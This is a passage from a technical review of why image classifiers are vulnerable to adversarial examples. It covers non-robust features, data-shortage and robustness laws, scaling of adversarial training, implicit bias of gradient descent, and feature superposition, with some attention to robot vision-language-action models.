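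Another objection is that the new network merely copies the old one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team largely accepted this description. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, the second may learn the association from its labels. But copying that association helps on unaltered photographs only if real frogs tend to have green backgrounds, which is what the team wanted to show.

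Fragile patterns also explain why attacks can transfer between networks with different weights, since networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network.

### Removing the fragile patterns

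If fragile patterns cause the weakness, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to try to make such images. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. They then gave the adjusted picture the photograph's label. The adjusted picture should contain the patterns that the adversarially trained network used, and anything left over from the unrelated picture should not help predict the label.

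Ordinary training on these pictures produced some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained this way classified 42.2% of test images correctly under attack with a budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. But at the usual budget of 8/255, the first network's accuracy was only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

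*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, and Crawford and colleagues report that it interprets this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues' own explanation is that the adjusted pictures still contain fragile patterns. When they used the newly trained network to make another set of pictures in the same way, the pictures looked like those made with an ordinary network. This explanation seems plausible, but it also means that nobody has yet produced a clean test of the idea. The experiment shows that changing only the data can make a network somewhat more robust to small changes in its input.

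### A toy model in which robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which fragile patterns force a choice between accuracy and robustness. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input value, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ values comes from a bell curve with an average of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta$ can be as small as $3/\sqrt{d}$.

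If $d$ is 3,072, as in a small colour image, then $\eta$ is about 0.054, and any one of the weak values gives the right label only about 52% of the time. Averaging the weak values cancels the noise. The average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the single strong value.

An attacker who can change every value by up to $2\eta$, or about 0.11, cannot turn $x_1$ from $+1$ into $-1$, but can move the average of the weak values from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. This reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

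A cleverer classifier cannot escape. Take any classifier that is right on 99% of unaltered inputs. In 5% of inputs $x_1$ is wrong, and the classifier's errors make up only 1% of all inputs, so it must still answer correctly on at least four fifths of that 5%. There it follows the weak values against $x_1$. The attacker can take an input in which $x_1$ is right and reverse the weak values. Statistically, the result looks exactly like an input of the opposite class in which $x_1$ is wrong, so the classifier follows the weak values at least 80% of the time, and this time they mislead it. Its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 20\% = 19\%$. In general, if $x_1$ is right with probability $p$ and the classifier errs on a share $\delta$ of unaltered inputs, its robust accuracy is at most

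$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training produces one that is over 99% accurate on unaltered inputs but under 1% accurate on attacked ones. Unlimited data would not change either result, because the weak values do help predict the label.

Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar with linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them no weight. When the researchers removed those pixels and trained in the ordinary way, the classifier became more robust and less accurate.

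In the toy model, no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate, but this probably isn't true for photographs. Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist. Even so, a classifier can learn to rely on fragile patterns when a robust alternative exists. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, yet ordinary training on it produces an accurate but fragile one.

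### Nakkiran's counterexample

The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial examples contain useful patterns, but perhaps not all do. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), a comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*, describes altered images that fool one network but that a group of ten similar networks still classifies correctly. These images succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, but against a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For the usual kind of attack, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

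When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on images from the usual attack classified 23.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, but one trained on the non-transferring images classified only 2.5% correctly. The second network learned nothing from the faint changes. It learned what a person would from the same images, which was to use the wrong labels, for example by calling every dog by the name given to dogs in the training set. It did this on 75.9% of new photographs.

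Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with some pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile while it was memorizing the wrong labels.

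Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They meant that repairing a network's quirks won't be enough if the data also contain fragile patterns. They added that Nakkiran's images support their account of transfer, because the images from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer. Both sides were largely right, though the original title was stronger than the claim the team later defended.

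How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks with the same design as the one they attacked, and measured how much each successful attack changed the group's combined output. An attack that hardly changed this output had exploited a quirk of one network. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks changed the group's output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. At 8/255, the usual budget, only 0.2% did, so standard attacks at that budget work almost entirely through patterns that separately trained networks share.

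The quirks are also fragile. After the small random crops, rotations and colour changes that Crawford and colleagues used in training, about 86% of the non-transferring images reverted to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's label. A robot's camera moves and the lighting varies, so attacks on shared patterns are probably the greater concern for robots.

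### Too few examples

The argument that training data is in short supply starts from how much data robustness needs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of inputs with $d$ values each. One class is centred on $\theta$ and the other on $-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector whose entries are typically about 1 in size. Each input value also has random noise with a standard deviation of up to about $d^{1/4}$, which is 7.4 when $d$ is 3,072. The noise makes it hard to tell the class from any single value, but all the values together are enough to identify it.

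A single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. The classifier uses that example as its weights, with the sign flipped if the example belongs to the second class. Most of these weights are mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it largely cancels and the true signal dominates.

An attacker can prevent this cancellation with the worst-case change from the linear explanation. Its effect grows with the sum of the weights' sizes, and the noise makes that sum about $d^{1/4}$ times too large. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The attack stops working once $\epsilon d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ is small, which requires

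$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from a factor of $\log d$, no learning method can succeed with fewer examples. The extra data needed therefore grows with $\sqrt{d}$. This is a growth rate in a simple model, and it can't be used to calculate how many demonstrations to record.

The type of data matters too. In a second model, every value is either $+1$ or $-1$, like the nearly black-and-white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but first rounding each value to $+1$ or $-1$ removes small changes, so one example is again enough. On real digits, adding such a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known against changes of 0.1. A defense's success on digits is therefore poor evidence that it will work on photographs.

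Results on CIFAR-10 showed clear signs of a shortage of training data. An adversarially trained network fitted essentially all of its training images even under attack, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The network could represent a decision boundary far enough from the 50,000 training images to resist the attack, but that boundary was still too close to many new images.

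### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

A network may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured a function's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. With $L = 1$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1. They proved that if a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ values each, and fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then

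$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the noise. The inputs here have a length of about 1. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ examples, but $L$ is then at least about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for a small colour image. To bring $L$ down to about 1, the model needs around $n \times d$ parameters.

The proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, $+1$ or $-1$, and choose one function with constant $L$ before seeing them. Because of concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same output on nearly all inputs, so it can't be close to $+1$ on many of them and close to $-1$ on many others. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

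$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law. About $n \times d$ parameters are also sufficient, because one can place a small bump of the right height at each example, and each bump takes $d$ numbers for its position and one for its height.

The law applies only when the labels contain some noise and the model fits part of it. A network that stops training before it memorises the noise can avoid the law, which matches what Nakkiran saw with the black and white images. The inputs must also obey concentration of measure, or be a mixture of groups that do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for more general data, around $n$ parameters may be enough. The original result is for squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that Das and others have since extended such laws to the losses that classifiers commonly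 use. Even where the law holds, a large network isn't necessarily smooth.

Bubeck and Sellke made an openly speculative estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. For the estimate, they replaced $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values.

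A similar calculation for OpenVLA depends heavily on that substitution. If we count one frame from each of its 970,000 demonstrations and use all 150,528 values as the dimension, the law requires about 146 billion parameters, roughly twenty times as many as the model has. With an effective dimension of 40, one published estimate for ImageNet, it requires only 39 million. Until someone can measure the right dimension for robot data, we can't use the law to tell whether a VLA is large enough.

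### Scaling up adversarial training

If the shortage is real, adversarial training should improve with more images and larger networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters. Image generators supplied up to 100 million artificial training pictures for each. The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images:

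$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Two of the terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better artificial images also lowered the loss. The researchers used the formula to divide computing power between network size and data, and trained a network on 500 million samples. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with a previous best of about 71%. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

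But they forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level, which they took to be human performance, would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their best run used a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends far beyond the data, and the ceiling in particular could be quite wrong. The slow improvement within the tested range, however, doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

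To see why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. On average, the people were 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the unaltered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their original labels. Some had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network.

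If people would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three colleagues are a very small sample, so the match could be a coincidence. But the finding that some images are invalid doesn't depend on the match, and it means that a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible goal. The network still did much worse than people with the invalid images removed, scoring 79.49% to their 96.46%.

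The best result has since risen only slightly. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% with a different type of network and much longer training. The highest figure in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models published in July 2026, is 75.28%. MeanSparse achieved it with the same network design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. The best result in 2017 was 45.8%, against an attack that was probably weaker than today's standard test. Most of the improvement came before 2024, and the newest models in Bunzel's comparison are from that year. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still describes robustness as unsolved even on this small dataset, and treats the scaling results as a reason to look for a different method.

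### More of the same data, or data that break the patterns

In both toy models, thousands of values each carry a little evidence about the class, and an accurate classifier adds it up. The models differ in how far the attacker can change each value compared with the gap between the classes. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, the classes differ in a typical value by about 2, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.25. Only noise hides the difference, so with enough examples plain averaging produces a robust classifier without adversarial training. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the classes differ in each weak value by $2\eta$, and the attacker can change it by the same amount, so more examples can't help. Which account fits photographs therefore depends on whether the patterns that networks use are larger or smaller than the largest change the attacker can make.

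Crawford and colleagues' measurements suggest that, for ordinary networks, changes smaller than the usual limit for adversarial attacks can alter the patterns that separately trained networks share. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.013, on average, was enough, compared with the usual limit of 0.031. For adversarially trained networks the figure was 0.051, so these networks rely on patterns that are harder to change.

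Accuracy under attack supports the same conclusion. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the two studies used different attacks and networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Training | Images | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original photographs | 0.7% | Crawford and colleagues |
| Ordinary | pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 2.0% | Crawford and colleagues |
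| Adversarial | original photographs | 61.6% | Crawford and colleagues |
| Adversarial | original photographs | 56.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| Adversarial | 90% artificial, 10% original | 73.8% | Wu and colleagues |

Adversarial training makes the fragile patterns unreliable, because in the altered images they indicate the wrong class. Using it on the original photographs alone raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to about 60%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding more images of the same kind raised robust accuracy by another 17 points and clean accuracy from 77% to 94%. Much of the loss in clean accuracy that had seemed necessary for robustness therefore came from a lack of data, at least for this network design, which is known to need a lot of it. Some loss remains, since the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%.

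The accounts seem to explain different parts of the problem. Fragile patterns explain why ordinary training leaves almost no robustness, and the shortage of data explains much of why adversarial training stops well short of human performance. A direct test would be to train a network in the ordinary way on the same tens of millions of artificial images and then attack it. If its robust accuracy stayed near zero, more data of the same kind would not be enough. CLIP, which had no adversarial training, is close to such a test, and Salvatore and colleagues still found the weakness in it.

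More data of the same kind, such as another thousand demonstrations recorded at the same table, should make a robot's policy better at the task, but on this evidence it would do little against an attacker. The team training the robot could instead collect or create frames in which the convenient patterns no longer predict the right action, but it would first have to know which patterns those are.

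## The view that gradient descent and compressed representations produce it

If image classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, a robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Some researchers blame gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. They have proved that in small networks it can reach a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. Others blame compressed representations. A layer may represent more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so the properties overlap and an attacker can disturb one by changing the others.

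### Many networks fit the data, and training reaches only some

Large networks usually have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights label every example correctly. Gradient descent reaches some of these settings and not others. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, because nobody writes it into the training objective. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that most settings that fit the training data would do badly on new data. Researchers therefore credit implicit bias with much of the success of large networks.

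The simplest case is a linear classifier with training examples that many different flat boundaries could separate. With the usual loss, gradient descent gradually turns the classifier's boundary towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. Here the bias helps, because no other flat boundary keeps every training example at least that far from the other class's side.

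Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved a related result for neural networks. It covers any network in which multiplying all the weights by a number $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. A two-layer network of ReLU units qualifies. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise.) Suppose that gradient descent, taking very small steps, has made the loss low enough that every training example gets the correct label. From then on the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle down, and they settle at a stationary point of this problem:

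$$\min_{\theta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's score for example $i$, and $y_i$ is the example's class, $+1$ or $-1$. The best solution has the smallest weights that give every example in class $+1$ a score of at least $1$ and every example in class $-1$ a score of at most $-1$. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the KKT conditions, but Vardi points out that it may not be even a local minimum.

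For a linear classifier, smaller weights with the same score mean a larger distance to the boundary, but in a network with hidden units, small weights don't always give a large distance.

### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose that images form 100 clusters in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and that 50 of the clusters contain bottles and the rest contain other things. Each cluster centre is 100 from the origin, in a direction at right angles to all the others, so any two centres are $100\sqrt{2}\approx 141$ apart. We can rotate the axes so that the centre of cluster $j$ has the value 100 on axis $j$ and 0 on all the others. The midpoint between a bottle centre and a non-bottle centre is about 71 from both, so no classifier can withstand changes longer than about 71 at every centre.

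One network that classifies all the centres correctly has a single unit for each class:

$$N_{\text{avg}}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{bottle}}x_j\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other}}x_j\Big)$$

Each unit points along the average of its class's centres. At any bottle centre the score is $100-0=100$. Now let an attacker lower all 50 bottle values by $t$ and raise the 50 other values by $t$. The score becomes

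$$(100-50t)-50t = 100-100t$$

which reaches zero at $t=1$. The length of this change is $\sqrt{100\times 1^2}=10$, so anything slightly longer reverses the answer. A random change of length 10 typically moves the score by only about 1.

A more robust network has one unit for each cluster, with a threshold halfway to the centre:

$$N_{\text{thr}}(x)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{bottle}}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-50)-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other}}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-50)$$

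At a bottle centre, one unit outputs 50 and the other 99 output zero. The attack with $t=1$ lowers the score only from 50 to 49, since none of the other values comes near its threshold. A change of length 50 can reduce the active unit's output to zero, but the score is then zero and the network gives no answer. To get a wrong answer, the attacker must lower the active value by 50 and raise one of the non-bottle values by 50. That change has length $\sqrt{50^2+50^2}\approx 71$, and no classifier can do better.

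The same attack on the averaging network works at every bottle centre, because the unit only adds up its 50 values, so it doesn't matter which one is 100. For a non-bottle image, the attacker reverses the signs. The attack depends only on where the centres are, so it also works on any other network that averages the same clusters.

The maximum-margin problem favours the fragile network. To compare them fairly, scale each network so that its score is $+1$ or $-1$ at the centres, and make its weights as small as that allows:

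| Network | Sum of squared weights | Length of change that reverses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One thresholded unit per cluster | 200 | 71 |
| One unit per cluster, no thresholds | 2 | 14 |
| One averaging unit per class | 0.28 | 10 |

Thresholds add much more to the sum of squared weights than input weights do. An input weight can be tiny because it multiplies values as large as 100, but a threshold multiplies nothing, so it must be large enough to cancel half the signal by itself. Each thresholded unit needs a threshold of about 1 and an output weight of about 1, so its squared weights add up to about 2, or about 200 for all the units. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) use a similar comparison between networks with and without thresholds in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* to show that networks with smaller weights can be less robust.

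### From the example to proofs

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens for a family of datasets in which the training points have equal length and lie nearly at right angles to one another. Some two-layer network labels all the points correctly and withstands changes up to a constant fraction of the points' length. But in every two-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single much smaller change, added to the points in one class and subtracted from those in the other, reverses the answer for every training point. The result holds when each class has a fair share of the points.

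It also needs few points compared with the number of dimensions, so the researchers trained networks on larger sets of random points. The points had $d$ = 100 to 1,000 dimensions, and each set had up to $d^{1.5}$ points, or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions. A single direction still reversed the answer for every point with nearly the lowest score, and these points made up at least 92% of each training set. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

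This result does not cover new images. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, addressed them for clusters like those in the example, with some scatter around each centre. They proved that a trained two-layer network classifies almost all new examples correctly, but that a single short change, added to or subtracted from each example, reverses almost all of its answers. For $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, the length of this change is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, while a robust network withstands changes proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. In the example these quantities are 10 and 100, though the theorem does not specify the constant in front of $\sqrt{d/k}$. As the example suggests, the trained network is more vulnerable because, near any image, it responds to movement in the directions of all the clusters, whereas the robust network responds to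 movement in the direction of only one.

The theorem holds for any number of hidden units, so a network as large as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires would still be fragile here. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since it also holds for very large training sets.

Frei and colleagues showed that the trained network is fragile, but not what it looks like. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that training from very small weights produces the averaging network. They calculated its breaking point as the length of the centres divided by $\sqrt{k}$, which gives the 10 in the example. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, then proved the conjecture in a slightly simpler setting, where training adjusts only the first layer. Their proof shows that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, every unit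 points almost exactly along the average of its class's centres.

### Finer labels, and a different kind of unit

Training on two labels can make a network average the clusters within each class. Li and colleagues proved that, in their setting, labelling the clusters separately prevents this. They trained a network to identify the cluster each example came from, then added up its probabilities for the clusters in each class. Each unit lined up with a single cluster centre, and the resulting two-class classifier was as robust as possible, up to a constant factor.

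Finer labels don't guarantee robustness on their own. Li and colleagues also constructed a network in which each unit points along its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. It names nearly every cluster correctly and its loss is close to zero, but it is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent doesn't produce this network, so with finer labels its implicit bias favours robustness.

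In experiments, one deep network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and another learned to identify all ten digits. The same comparison was made on CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two groups of five. On both datasets, the network trained on ten labels did better under attack at the two-class task. However, CIFAR-10 normally has ten labels, and ordinary training on them leaves almost no robustness at the usual attack budget. The result shows that coarse labels make the weakness worse, but it gives less reason to expect that still finer labels would remove it.

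Min and Vidal kept the two labels but multiplied each ReLU unit's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so that a unit responds weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. A unit that averages 50 clusters has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.14$ with each centre. If the power is two, its output at each centre falls to 2% of what it was, while a unit that points along one centre keeps its full output there.

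While the weights are still small, every example that activates an ordinary ReLU unit pulls on it equally, and the unit drifts towards their average. The examples closest in angle to an altered unit pull on it hardest, which changes where training leads. Min and Vidal proved only part of this argument, for training on the cluster centres themselves, but a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions behaved as they expected. Their network was also more robust than an ordinary one at telling even digits from odd, and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. Its units had not learned the individual digits, though, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

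### How far two-layer proofs reach

These proofs show that gradient descent can produce the weakness even when the classes are far apart and examples are plentiful. In such cases, neither high dimensionality nor a shortage of data is needed to explain it. How much of the weakness in real vision models arises this way is much less certain.

The proofs assume unusually tidy data. For 100 clusters at right angles in 10,000 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' conditions would require a typical image to lie within about 0.25 of its cluster's centre, when the centres are 141 apart. Li and colleagues' proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. But they also saw averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, where this rule suggests ten billion, so the condition may reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour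 of networks.

The networks in the proofs are also very simple. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and Vardi describes the implicit bias of such networks as poorly understood. Most current vision and language models have these connections, including the language model in OpenVLA. Frei and colleagues mention an extension to a broader family of networks, but their own proof covers two-layer networks.

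Convergence is also slow. For linear classifiers, the remaining distance to the maximum-margin solution generally shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the distance left after a million steps would take about a trillion steps in total. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the step size in their experiments to get close enough. The finite-time proof by Li and colleagues avoids this problem, which makes it the most relevant to networks trained in practice. Even this proof does not cover fine-tuning a VLA, which starts from the weights of its ancestor model and not from the tiny random weights that the proof requires.

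### Two features in one dimension

Unlike averaging, which discards the information about which cluster an image came from, superposition keeps such information but stores it in overlapping form. A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as the presence of a wheel, usually as a direction in the space of the layer's values. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

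Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each present with a small probability $p$, independently of each other. Their value is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The layer stores a single number $h$, from which the next layer reads both:

$$h=f_1-f_2,\qquad \hat f_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(h),\qquad \hat f_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

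If only $f_1$ is present, $h$ is 1 and the next layer reads both features correctly. It also does so if only $f_2$ is present, or neither. If both are present, they cancel, and the next layer reads both as absent. With $p=0.01$, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. The average squared error is $2p^2=0.0002$, compared with 0.01 for a layer that stores only $f_1$ and always reports $f_2$ as absent. The error on ordinary inputs is therefore 50 times smaller when the layer stores both, so training to reduce that error favors storing both.

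An attacker can exploit the rare combinations of features. If an image contains $f_1$, adding some of $f_2$ lowers the reading of $f_1$ without changing $f_1$ itself. With many overlapping features, the attacker can change each one slightly so that their effects on one reading add up. If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, and we ignore the ReLU cut-offs, the most damaging change of a given length moves a reading $\sqrt{100/20}\approx 2.2$ times as far as it would without overlap.

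That factor alone is too small to explain why barely visible changes are enough. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the damage accumulates because the disturbed features of one layer are the inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlap again. This is plausible, but their controlled experiments used networks too small to test it.

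### Controlling the overlap in toy models

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. They couldn't set the amount of superposition directly, so they varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks store more features when the features are rarer. The more features a network stored, the more an attack limited to a tenth of the average input length damaged its reconstructions. Elhage and others had proposed a link between superposition and vulnerability in 2022. When Gorton and Lewis repeated that group's earlier attack, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

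The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small disturbances to combine. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in networks trained on equally rare features. This helps with a weakness of the main experiment, where changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to measure robustness. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so superposition can't fully explain robustness even in this small model.

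Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and scores each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The change that most favours class $b$ over class $a$ is then

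$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

When classes overlap, this change also alters the evidence for classes that seem unrelated to $a$ or $b$. A standard attack that searches by following the loss found changes similar to those the formula predicts. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0.

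The formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition, so this agreement doesn't establish the cause. The better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network then learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. An attack counted only if it changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same, which the researchers could check by adding up the evidence again. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

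### Why attacks would transfer

Superposition also gives a testable, quantitative explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks have the same best attacks if their arrangements of features differ only by a rotation. They then varied how tightly the data constrained the arrangement. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different random starting weights placed the classes at different angles, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When evidence for all the classes followed one shared cyclic pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

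The cluster proofs explain transfer by a shared set of centres, and the data view explains it by shared fragile patterns. In all these accounts, the training data make separately trained networks alike, so we can't tell which account is right from the transfer Szegedy and colleagues found between networks that shared no training images. Superposition adds a prediction of how much transfer there should be, although Stevinson and colleagues measured the rates above only on their artificial task.

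### Evidence from larger networks

Nobody can yet switch superposition on and off in a full-size vision model, or even list its features. Stevinson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking only at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small squares, and narrowed the layer just before the class scores. They measured how far each successful attack pushed the image towards every class other than the original and the target, and compared this with how much the class directions overlapped.

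The correlation was 0.89 when the network compressed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two dimensions, and 0.16 when it used ten dimensions. Tighter compression made the pattern of the attacks easier to predict from the overlaps, as the theory predicts. But the two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unaltered images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network.

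Shi and colleagues report that the robustness of these networks remained low and roughly constant. If overlap in the last layer were the main cause of the weakness, a wider layer should have made them noticeably more robust. Attacks seem to exploit this overlap when it is present and to succeed by other means otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and that it may be a secondary cause in networks with plenty of capacity.

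They also found overlap without an artificial bottleneck. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that a 384-dimensional layer used. As stronger weight decay cut that number from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. It became strong only after the penalty had left the network using fewer than one dimension per class.

For intermediate layers, the evidence is even less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. They estimated each layer's features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks have less superposition. A strong attack also increased the number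 of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128.

Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, and adversarial training may simplify a network's internal values in other ways. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Bereska and others, who counted active features differently and found that the count can rise as robustness improves, particularly when the task is easy for the network. The two measures can therefore change in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence about what causes the weakness in full-size models.

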